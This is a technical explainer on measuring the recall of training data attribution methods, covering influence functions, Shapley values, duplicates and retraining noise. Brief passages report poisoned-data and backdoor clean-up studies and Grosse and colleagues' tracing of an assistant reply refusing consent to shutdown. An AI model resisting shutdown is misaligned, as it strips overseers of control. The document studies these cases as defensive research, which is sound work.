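# Measuring the recall of training data attribution

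## What attribution methods return and what they can miss

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by how much it contributed to a particular model behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) breaks the task into three choices: the behaviour to explain, the unit of training data to score (usually a document, sometimes a token or a whole dataset), and the measure of influence. A method returns one number per training example. A large positive number usually means the example pushed the model towards the behaviour, and a negative number usually means it pushed the model away. Most users sort the examples by score and keep only the top ten or the top thousand, so they miss influential examples that rank lower or were never scored.

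In training data attribution, a query is the model output whose training sources someone wants to find. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) traced thousands of factual queries, such as the completion "USA" for the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages. Some of those passages may state outright that the college is in the United States. Others may only mention it beside an American town, or make "USA" a more likely word after "country:". For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40 percent of the passages the method ranked highest stated the fact, and roughly another 40 percent matched at least part of one of the names in it. Some results looked stranger. The top passage for the query that places the Munich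 Symphony Orchestra in Germany was a note about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

### How the methods score an example

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one passage, training the model again, and measuring how much the model's score on the query changes (the probability it gives to "USA", say). That change is the passage's leave-one-out effect. Doing this for every passage in C4 would take 365 million training runs, and chance variation between runs can hide so small an effect. Deleting one passage at a time also underestimates the influence of passages that support the same answer. If fifty passages state the same fact, removing one may change almost nothing. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that a group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual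 effects.

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into deep learning from robust statistics. The idea is to ask how the model's parameters would shift if a training example *z* counted very slightly less, and what that shift would do to the loss on the query *q*, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The score is a gradient times an inverse Hessian times another gradient:

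$$I(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The right-hand factor, the gradient of the loss on *z*, has one number for each of the model's parameters θ and shows which way training on *z* pushes the model. The left-hand factor is the gradient of the loss on the query *q*. When the two gradients line up, a step that helps the model predict *z* also helps it predict *q*. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move, and Koh and Liang liken its role to the "resistance" of the other training points. Its inverse gives less weight to directions that the rest of the data constrains tightly and more weight to directions that it barely constrains.

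A toy model with two parameters shows the effect. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1/4. A training example with gradient (2, 0) scores 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and one with gradient (0, 1) scores 1 × 4 = 4. Without the inverse Hessian, the scores would be 2 and 1, reversing the ranking.

With the sign used here, a positive score means that *z* helped, so removing it would raise the loss on the query by roughly *I*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front because it describes adding weight to *z*. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, therefore read a negative score as helpful. An auditor who mixes up the two conventions will retrieve harmful examples when looking for helpful ones, and vice versa.

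Influence estimates for language models rest on several approximations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses a structured approximation called EK-FAC for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, uses a different approximation and also compresses the gradients, but its index of C4 still filled 87 terabytes. The derivation of influence functions also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss, which is generally not true of neural networks. Practitioners work around this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix ("damping") so that they can invert it.

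Plain gradient similarity omits the Hessian and scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. This takes little compute, but examples with large gradients rank high whatever the query. In Chang and colleagues' test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, raw dot products put a sentence stating the queried fact in the top ten for 11 percent of queries. Scaling every gradient to the same length raised that to 36 percent, and the full TrackStar method, which also corrects for curvature, reached 50 percent.

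Another family of methods compares internal representations. These methods run the query and each training example through the model, take the vector of activations each produces, and rank the examples by how close their vectors are to the query's. RepSim, for example, uses the activations at the last token of the final layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which uses this kind of similarity search, says the results should not be read as causal, because the search finds training data that the model represents as similar to its output, and retraining without that data might change nothing.

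Word-overlap methods ignore the model. The standard formula, BM25, comes from document search. It adds up the words that a query and a document share, gives rare words more weight, counts each repetition of a word for less than the one before, and corrects for document length. BM25 is very good at finding supporting examples, meaning texts that state or imply the fact, whether or not they affected the model. On the same Wikipedia sentences, it placed a supporting example in the top ten for 77 percent of Chang and colleagues' queries, far ahead of TrackStar. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one further step on each retrieved sentence, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as those BM25 retrieved.

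These families differ in accuracy and also pick out different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, ran 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models and found low agreement across families, with negligible correlation between the rankings of gradient methods and those of text-embedding methods. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters. Low agreement cannot show which ranking is right, but it makes it risky to assume that one family's top list contains what another family would have found.

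### Precision and recall

Document search has two standard measures for a list of results. Write *R* for the retrieved set, the examples a method returns, and *S* for the set of all influential examples in the corpus. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Precision is the share of retrieved examples that are influential, while recall is the share of all influential examples that are retrieved. Computing precision for the top ten results requires judging only those ten examples. Recall is harder to compute because its denominator is the number of influential examples in the entire corpus, including those that no method ranked highly.

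Checking every training example is infeasible, and checking at random finds almost no targets because they are so rare. In the Wikipedia data, an average fact had 2.5 supporting sentences among 19.6 million, or about one in 8 million. A reader can recognise a supporting sentence, but testing whether an example influenced the model may require a training run, with noisy results.

An attribution method can have high precision but very low recall. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a given grammatical pattern, then measured what share of each method's top ten results contained it. For one pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars", the share reached 86 percent. But this covers only ten results, and if a corpus held 5,000 sentences of the pattern, even a perfect top ten would recover 0.2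 percent of them. To save computation, the researchers also scored only a sample of the base corpus, about 5 million sentences, so influential sentences outside the sample could not appear in the results.

Chang and colleagues use the label "Recall@10" for a hit rate, the share of queries with at least one supporting example in the top ten. A query with forty supporting passages therefore counts as a full success even if only one of them is found. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured recall itself, the share of supporting documents found, by teaching a model invented facts from documents they had written for the purpose. EK-FAC found 70 percent of the documents when there was one per fact and 45 percent when there were fifty, so a method's recall can fall when there are more documents to find.

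### When the missing examples matter

The harm from missed examples is clearest when a developer is trying to remove bad data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) used influence functions to trace a poisoned image model's odd behaviour back to the training examples that an attacker had tampered with, starting from as little as one affected test image, and then retrained the model without them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens on small image classifiers when some tampered examples are missed. The researchers tampered with 1 percent of the training images in most of their tests, for instance by painting a small white patch in a corner and changing the label. They revealed only a fraction α of the tampered images to the developer, so α is equivalent to recall. Even when α was 80 percent, retraining without the known images did not remove the harm.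 *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that any examples nobody identified stay in the data that the developer keeps.

In an exception among Goel and colleagues' own results, a technique that weakens selected parameters instead of retraining removed the white-patch attack with only 10 percent of the tampered images known. It failed completely on a different manipulation, which swapped labels between two classes, and it lowered overall accuracy. So the recall that a clean-up needs depends partly on the repair technique. The known images were also drawn at random from the tampered ones, which probably made the clean-up easier than it would be with images found by a real attribution method. The examples such a method misses tend to be similar by its own measure, so a method with 80 percent recall could miss every example of one type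 of poison.

A developer who has to delete unlawfully obtained text also needs to find every copy, since one overlooked copy keeps the text in training. Omissions matter for credit too. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that blanket licences could handle some payments to creators without fine-grained tracing, but reputation depends on naming the right person. A writer whom the method misses gets no credit, even if the rest of the list is accurate.

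Recall also matters, though less obviously, for explaining a model's behaviour. Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For their largest model, the top results included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another about a man close to death in a desert. These results don't establish that the model picked up a survival theme from fiction, because the researchers could search only a fraction of the training corpus and thought they had probably missed even more influential passages. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so the top ten are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of the causes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar limit in studying emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely.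 Influence scores identified examples that raised or lowered the rate of misbehaviour, but the true effect of each example remained unknown because measuring it would require retraining, which takes a great deal of compute.

Other uses don't need high recall. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights phrases in a model's reply that occur word for word in its training data and shows documents containing them. For each phrase, it retrieves at most ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. Someone checking a claim about the Space Needle needs only a relevant page or two, so leaving out further matches does little harm. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the matches as causes of the output.

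### A corpus of a million documents

Suppose a model was trained on 1,000,000 documents, and an auditor wants to trace one of its answers to the training data. The auditor counts a document as influential if removing it and retraining the model would lower the probability of that answer by more than a threshold fixed in advance. By this definition 400 documents are influential, or one in 2,500, but the auditor does not know that number. Other definitions would give other counts.

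The auditor runs two attribution methods and keeps the top 1,000 documents from each.

| | Method A | Method B | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Influential documents | 200 | 160 | 120 |
| Precision | 20% | 16% | 40% |
| Recall | 50% | 40% | 30% |

With enough time and computing power, the auditor can fill in the first three rows by judging every document on the two lists. The auditor can't fill in the last row, because that requires knowing that the whole corpus holds 400 influential documents. Judging 1,000 documents drawn at random from the corpus would find 0.4 influential ones on average, and about two times in three it would find none. Method A found 200 influential documents. Its recall would be 100 percent if the corpus held no others and 10 percent if it held 2,000 in total, and the method's list of 1,000 documents could be the same in both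 cases.

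## Deciding which examples count as influential

Recall can be calculated only after someone defines which documents count as influential. The auditor used leave-one-out effects to arrive at 400 influential documents. A different definition might give 40 or 4,000 for the same model and corpus, which would change Method A's recall even though its list stayed the same.

Most of the candidate definitions compare models trained on different parts of the data. Let *D* be the full training set, *z* one example, and *v*(*A*) the query's score after training on a subset *A*, averaged over many runs because training runs vary by chance. The score could be the probability of "USA" after the prompt about Carleton College.

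### The candidate definitions

The simplest definition, textual support, counts every example that supports a fact, regardless of the model. Yu and colleagues could treat such documents as the true causes because they had invented the facts, so the model had nowhere else to learn them. With an ordinary corpus, the model may have learned a fact elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues took a model trained on Wikipedia that had learned about a fifth of 3,221 facts. They retrained it without the sentences that named both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, or named only one if that name was fairly rare. The retrained model lost only 261 of the facts the original had learned. For queries that did depend on the deleted text, only 19 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both entities, while 66 percent named one. A high score doesn't prove that a sentence mattered, but the text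 that supports a fact is clearly not the same as the text a model learns it from, as the contrast between BM25 and TrackStar already suggested.

The leave-one-out definition counts every example whose removal lowers the score by more than a threshold τ:

$$\{\,z : v(D) - v(D \setminus \{z\}) > \tau\,\}$$

It answers a question that anyone can understand, namely what would have happened without this document.

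Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided retraining for each example separately. They trained a few thousand image classifiers, each on a random 70 percent of the data, and compared the classifiers that had seen *z* with those that hadn't. Every run includes some examples and omits others, so the same runs serve for all of them. This measures an average effect over random subsets:

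$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\,v(A \cup \{z\}) - v(A)\,\big]$$

where *A* is a random subset without *z*. An example counts if this average is above τ.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages an example's effect over subsets of every size. If we add the training examples one at a time and retrain after each, the Shapley value of *z* is the average rise in the score when *z* is added, taken over all possible orders. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists the properties that uniquely define it, including that interchangeable examples get equal values and that the values of all examples add up to the total score. Calculating it exactly requires a model for every subset of the data, so in practice researchers only estimate it.

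Finally, influence can be defined for groups. A group *G* is influential if *v*(*D*) − *v*(*D* \ *G*) exceeds τ, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the corresponding change in loss as the natural ground truth for a subset. But recall is calculated from individual examples, and an influential group can include irrelevant ones, since adding them usually leaves the group influential. One workable rule counts *z* if it belongs to some minimal group, which is an influential group that would no longer be influential if any one member were returned to the training data. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the corpus, so nobody can list them all for a language model.

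Researchers can instead test a group chosen in advance, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with grammatical patterns. A positive result shows that the group matters as a whole, but not that every member matters or that nothing outside the group does. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a parallel study by Dai and colleagues, who filtered a corpus for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential of the unmatched sentences hurt accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

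### Five copies of one document

These definitions can give very different results when the training data contains duplicates. Suppose an output appears exactly when at least one of *m* copies of a document is in the training data, so the score *v* is 1 if any copy is present and 0 otherwise. With one copy, removing it has an effect of 1, but with two or more, removing any one leaves another in place, so every leave-one-out effect is 0. The influential set is then empty and recall is undefined (0/0), even though removing all the copies would eliminate the output. Examples that are similar but not identical also lower each other's leave-one-out scores, according to *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024).

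With random subsets, a copy changes the output only when all the other copies are missing. If each other copy stays in with probability *p*, this happens with probability

$$(1-p)^{m-1}$$

With five copies and *p* = 0.5, each copy has an average effect of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Each copy's Shapley value is 1/*m*, or 0.2, because only the first copy added raises the score and each of the *m* copies is equally likely to be first. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) derives equivalent formulas for clusters of interchangeable data points.

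| Copies | Leave-one-out | Random subsets, *p* = 0.7 | Random subsets, *p* = 0.5 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.05 |

When the subsets hold half the data, Feldman and Zhang's measure is closer to the Banzhaf value than to the Shapley value, which they suggest it approximates. For five copies of an example, it differs from the Shapley value by more than a factor of three. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset *size*. Most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, so the Banzhaf value gives little weight to the rare small subsets in which a single copy makes the difference.

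The Shapley value handles duplicates best, but it can still miss them. With a threshold of 0.05, none of twenty copies would exceed it. Any definition that compares each example with a fixed threshold will miss duplicates if there are enough of them.

To see how this affects recall, suppose the score is the sum of two parts. Having at least one of the five copies adds 0.6, and a sixth document, *U*, adds 0.4 regardless of the copies. *U* doesn't state the fact but makes the answer word more likely. By the formulas above, each copy has an average effect of 0.0375 over half-size subsets and a Shapley value of 0.12, while *U* gets 0.4 on both measures. An attribution method returns ten documents, including *U* and one of the copies.

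| Definition (threshold 0.05) | Influential examples | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual support | five copies | 1 | 20% |
| Leave-one-out effect | *U* | 1 | 100% |
| Average over random subsets | *U* | 1 | 100% |
| Shapley value | *U* and five copies | 2 | 33% |
| Member of a minimal group | *U* and five copies | 2 | 33% |

The method's list is identical in every row, but its recall can be 100 percent under one definition of "influential" and 20 percent under another. A reader who sees only the number can't tell which definition was used.

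Real duplicates behave in a similar way, though less drastically. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique and the other 500 formed 100 clusters of five, each with one true answer and four near-duplicates that had a single token swapped at random. They measured how much each record lowered the model's loss on every record, including itself.

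For a unique record, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest, but for a record with near-duplicates it was only 1.3 times. A record's influence on itself fell from 1.41 for unique records to about 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. In the all-or-nothing example, five copies and half-size subsets would have cut this self-influence to a sixteenth, so the loss here probably kept falling as the model saw more copies. A threshold of 1 would still have counted most unique records as influential on themselves and left out almost all the duplicated ones. However, the models reproduced the duplicated answers much more closely, with an average overlap score (BLEU) of 0.36 against 0.07. A leave-one-out style of definition can therefore exclude the text that the model has memorised best.

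Benchmarks can also be biased against duplicated evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied evidence inside documents, which researchers usually test by masking part of a page and checking whether the answer gets worse. One procedure for building test questions masks each element in turn and discards ambiguous cases. It kept 68 percent of the questions whose evidence appeared once, but only 37 percent (11 of 30) of those with a second copy. A benchmark for training data attribution built from single deletions would probably over-represent unique documents in the same way.

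### Scoring a group of similar examples

The group definition handles copies correctly, but someone has to estimate the effect of removing a group. The standard shortcut is to add up the members' influence functions, which assumes that the examples act independently. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. Their estimate of how much the query loss rises when *G* is removed is

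$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(q)^\top u_G \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_G^\top H_q\, u_G, \qquad u_G = \sum_{z \in G} H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here *u*_G/*n* is roughly the change in the parameters from removing the group. The left-hand term is the ordinary sum of influence functions. The right-hand term uses *H*_q, the matrix of second derivatives of the query loss, and is a sum of contributions, one for each pair of examples in the group. A pair's contribution is typically positive when the two examples move the parameters in similar directions.

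When the examples in a group are alike, the pair term grows with the square of the group's size. Suppose removing one example raises the loss by 0.010 through the plain sum and by 0.002 through the pair term. For ten identical examples, the plain sum gives 10 × 0.010 = 0.10 and the pair term gives 100 × 0.002 = 0.20, so the plain sum accounts for only a third of the estimated effect. The plain sum errs in the other direction when it is used to estimate what similar examples would *add* to a training set, because it counts their shared benefit several times.

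Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on groups deliberately made similar, using six combinations of dataset and model. They retrained without each group and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The correction improved the rank correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. The largest model in this test was a small image classifier. The formula also assumes that removing the group changes the parameters only slightly, which may not be true when the group is a set of copies that an output depends on entirely. It scores a group that someone has already proposed, so it can't by itself produce the complete influential set needed to measure recall.

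### Threshold, sign, unit and copies

After choosing one of these definitions, an auditor still has to choose several settings, including the threshold for counting an effect as influential. Feldman and Zhang selected influential pairs (a training image and a test image) twice on the same dataset, using 2,000 models each time, and set their threshold at 0.15 because the two selections then agreed well. One contained 1,095 pairs and the other 1,062, and about 82 percent of each appeared in the other. This guards against noise, but an effect of 0.14 could still be important. With subsets of 70 percent, the same threshold would exclude every member of a trio of copies in the all-or-nothing example.

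Whether an example passes the threshold for influence can also depend on whether the change is measured in probability or log probability. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.89 is the same size as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, but in log probability, which most influence functions use, the second is about 60 times as large.

The sign of an example's effect also matters. Hammoudeh and Lowd call examples that improve the score proponents and those that worsen it opponents. Sindlinger and colleagues found opponents by accident when their filtered model got some facts right that the full model had got wrong. For example, deleting sentences about Warsaw could lead a model to correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. A definition based on the absolute size of the effect would put both kinds in one set, so a method that found every proponent but no opponents would have mediocre recall.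 It is better to compute recall separately for each kind.

A related choice is whether to score influence on one sentence or on the difference between two. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences both ways, first by their influence on a correct sentence, then by that influence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. For some grammatical patterns the two rankings agreed fairly closely. For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), only the second ranking identified the relevant training sentences, presumably because much of what makes the correct sentence likely also makes the incorrect one likely.

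The unit of training data changes the denominator of recall. A long document may owe all its influence to one sentence, and splitting it into twenty passages turns one influential example into one influential passage and nineteen irrelevant ones. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence for their invented facts was concentrated in a few tokens per document. In one test, a simple gradient method that averaged over every token recovered about 1 percent of the right documents. It recovered all of them after the researchers kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens and switched to a loss that doesn't give less weight to words the model already predicts confidently. The influential documents were the same throughout, so a method can compute scores in one unit while the auditor counts in another.

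For payments, the natural unit is the source. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) scores copyright owners, and notes that two owners with nearly identical data would both get leave-one-out scores close to zero. If one publisher owns all five copies in the example above, removing that publisher has an effect of 1, but if five publishers own one each, removing any one of them has no effect. Shapley values also depend on the choice of unit. If one publisher owns four copies and another owns one, adding up the document values gives them 0.8 and 0.2, but scoring the publishers directly gives each 0.5, since either one's copies would have been enough.

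An auditor can count near-duplicates individually or count each cluster once. In the six-document example, a method that found *U* and one copy has a recall of 2 in 6 the first way and 2 in 2 the second. The auditor also needs a rule for what makes two texts near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues' versions differed by a token, while Yu and colleagues' fifty documents per fact used different wording and examples. Merging the fifty documents for each fact into one cluster would count facts instead of texts, and recall would become a hit rate.

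### Weighting by influence instead of counting

Influence-weighted recall avoids the threshold. Write φ(*z*) for the chosen measure of influence and φ⁺(*z*) for its positive part, which is φ(*z*) when that is above zero and zero otherwise. Then

$$\text{influence-weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{z \in R} \varphi^{+}(z)}{\sum_{z \in D} \varphi^{+}(z)}$$

This proposed measure is the share of all positive influence that comes from the retrieved set *R*. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Sindlinger and colleagues report it.

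Influence-weighted recall measures the share of total influence that comes from the documents a method finds. It works better than counting influential documents when influence tails off gradually, because there is then no natural place to set the threshold. Suppose one document has an effect of 0.5, a hundred others have effects of 0.005 each, and a method finds only the first. Its recall by count is 100 percent with a threshold of 0.006 and 1 percent with a threshold of 0.004, but its influence-weighted recall is 50 percent in both cases. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that such tails are common in language models.

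The measure of influence still has to be chosen, because copies distort the weights just as they distort the counts. In the six-document example, the method that found *U* and one copy holds 100 percent of the leave-one-out influence, 74 percent of the average influence over half-size subsets, and 52 percent of the Shapley value. The Shapley value is the most natural basis, since its values add up to the whole score. (If some values are negative, the positive ones add up to more than that.)

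Noise is a more serious problem for the weighted version than for a count with a sensible threshold. Suppose a million documents have no true effect, and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. About half the errors are positive, and those add up to roughly 400, far more than a true total of 1. An auditor therefore can't treat the sum of noisy scores over a whole corpus as the total influence. Weighting is also wrong when every item matters, however small its influence. A method can find the documents that account for 99 percent of the influence and still miss a hundred that the developer has a legal duty to delete.

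### Matching the definition to the use

The definition of "influential" should depend on how the list of examples will be used. An example counts as influential if omitting it from the list would make that use fail or give a wrong result.

Someone who only wants to check a fact needs textual support, with copies counted once. If a single author asks whether withdrawing one article would change an output, the leave-one-out effect measures that change, and zero is the correct result even when it is due to copies elsewhere. For dividing payments, the Shapley value at the level of the rights holder is the better choice, together with influence-weighted recall, because two owners of the same text shouldn't both receive nothing. Explaining a behaviour requires an average over random subsets or an estimated Shapley value, with near-duplicates merged so that one much-copied page doesn't dominate,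 and with opponents reported separately.

Removing data is the most demanding use of attribution. To remove a poisoned behaviour, a developer should define the influential set by the effect of removing examples together, and count each copy separately, since deleting only four of the five copies in the example above would change nothing. If the developer is required to delete particular text, such as unlawfully obtained material, the set is every document that contains the text, whatever its effect on the model.

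## Judging whether one example was influential

After choosing a definition of "influential", an auditor has to apply it to individual documents. In the million-document example, the two methods' lists contain 1,700 distinct documents in total, and the auditor has to judge each one. The auditor can retrain the model without the document, run a training test that takes less compute, or have a person or a language model read the text. These tests take very different amounts of time and compute, and they don't all measure the same thing.

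### Retraining with and without the document

Retraining measures the leave-one-out effect directly. The auditor trains some models on all the data and others without the document, using many random seeds, and compares their average scores on the query. Averaging is necessary because the seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data, and changing it usually affects the score much more than removing one document does.

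Suppose the models trained on everything give the answer a probability of 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds, and removing the document lowers the average by 0.002. Write σ for the standard deviation and δ for the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect in a test at the 5 percent level, the auditor needs about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

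runs per arm, where one arm is the models trained with the document and the other is those trained without it. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level, the 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and the 2 from the noise in both averages. Here the effect is a tenth of the standard deviation, so each arm needs about 1,570 runs.

| Effect as a share of σ | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
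| 0.01 | 157,000 |

This formula applies to distinguishing an effect from zero. Under the leave-one-out definition, a document is influential if its effect exceeds a threshold τ, so δ becomes the distance between the effect and τ. A document whose effect is just above τ could need an almost unlimited number of runs, so the auditor should allow a verdict of "undecided" when the confidence interval includes τ.

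The auditor also has to know σ to use the formula. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates it from as few as two seeds per training set by averaging over many training sets. For a small language model, the noise variance was only 0.39 times the variance from switching between large random subsets of the data, but removing one document is a far smaller change.

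Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise for single examples in small image classifiers. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they compared 50 models trained with the training image and 50 trained without it (five late checkpoints from each of ten runs). They computed a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the training image had no effect. When each run had a different initialisation, the average p-value was 0.69 with 500 training photographs and 0.33 with 150 handwritten digits. For the digits, it fell to 0.025 when all runs started from the same parameters and differed only in the order of the data. The test treats all 2,500 pairings of a model trained with the image and a model trained without it as independent. They aren't, so the true p-values are probably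 higher. Only a few pairs of images showed a clear effect.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leave-one-out effects are "not broken, just noisy", and that an auditor with enough training runs could measure them.

One way to need fewer runs is to pair them. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained a small language model on 1,024 text sequences, then retrained it without each of 50 sequences in turn, using 50 seeds throughout. Within a seed, all the runs had the same initial parameters and the same batches, and the researchers took the removed sequence out of its batch without moving any other. If the scores of paired runs have correlation *r*, the number of pairs needed is

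$$15.7\,(1-r)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

so a correlation of 0.9 would cut 1,570 to 157. The correlation may be much lower in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that training is chaotic enough for a tiny change in the data to send two runs with the same seed to quite different solutions. In ordinary training code, removing one example can also change when all the later ones appear.

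Li and colleagues' experiment took 2,550 training runs (50 with all the data and 2,500 with one sequence missing). They used the same runs for 487 queries, which gave them 24,350 measured effects. Retraining therefore takes much less compute per verdict when an auditor has many queries about the same documents. But these runs were on a corpus of a thousand short texts, which is far smaller than a web-scale corpus.

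### Influence as a change in a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of query scores from training with and without it. Comparing the means gives the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds. One could instead compare the variances or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

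Which training point counts as most influential can depend on whether we measure the change in the average prediction or in the whole distribution of predictions. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' toy regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs, and that point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Most uses of attribution are about the average, but an auditor who wants to know why a model misbehaves after some training runs and not others would need the whole distribution.

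Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, turn the comparison into a hypothesis test. Imagine someone who gets the query's score from one trained model and has to guess whether the example was in its training data. The guesser can wrongly say that the example was missing (with probability α) or wrongly say that it was present (with probability β). The more influential the example, the lower both error rates can be. When the two distributions of scores are normal with the same spread, one number describes the whole trade-off:

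$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In this case the size of μ is the gap between the two averages divided by σ, so it is the same δ/σ that determines the number of retraining runs. If μ is 0.1 and the guesser accepts a 5 percent rate of false alarms, a single run reveals a missing example only about 6 percent of the time.

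Averaging an example's effect over training runs can hide differences that matter. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing training point X always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing point Y raises it by 1 percentage point in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will retrain only once should remove X, but one who will retrain many times and keep the best model should remove Y. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of very many small, similar updates, the trade-off between the two errors approaches the normal form, and μ alone is then enough to rank examples.

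Measuring μ by retraining would take hundreds of runs, so Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, estimates it during a single run, with an auxiliary model to cancel out shared trends. In the language-model experiment, the algorithm used 100 checkpoints. At each one, it measures how similar the query's gradient is to the gradients of a random batch that includes the example and to those of a batch that doesn't. It then tries every cut-off for separating the two sets of similarities, converts each pair of error rates into a value of μ, and keeps the largest. Keeping the largest value probably inflates the estimates, even for examples with no effect. Checkpoints from one run are also an imperfect substitute for independent runs.

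To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with answers slanted against Joe Biden and 50 similar ones about abortion to a clean instruction dataset, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it. f-INE ranked more than 60 percent of the Biden examples in its top 20 percent, compared with 44 percent for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. Over three seeds, f-INE's scores also varied 64 percent less than LESS's, relative to their mean. One of the added examples, a story about Biden's childhood with a faintly cynical ending, scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS, because its gradient matched the query's strongly at a few checkpoints but hardly at all on average.

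On handwritten digits with a fifth of the labels wrong, f-INE found the mislabelled images about as well as TracIn, an older gradient method, and outperformed influence functions by about 4 percent on average. These experiments show that f-INE ranks planted examples well and fairly consistently. They don't compare μ with the effect of removing a single example and retraining, so an auditor couldn't yet use a value of μ to decide whether an example was influential.

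### Continued training and the tail-patch test

Retraining takes less compute if both arms start from a checkpoint saved late in training and run only the remaining steps. If the checkpoint is 95 percent of the way through, each run takes a twentieth of the compute, and the shared starting point removes the variation due to initialisation. Nguyen and colleagues note that Koh and Liang obtained some of their reference values by training further from the finished model.

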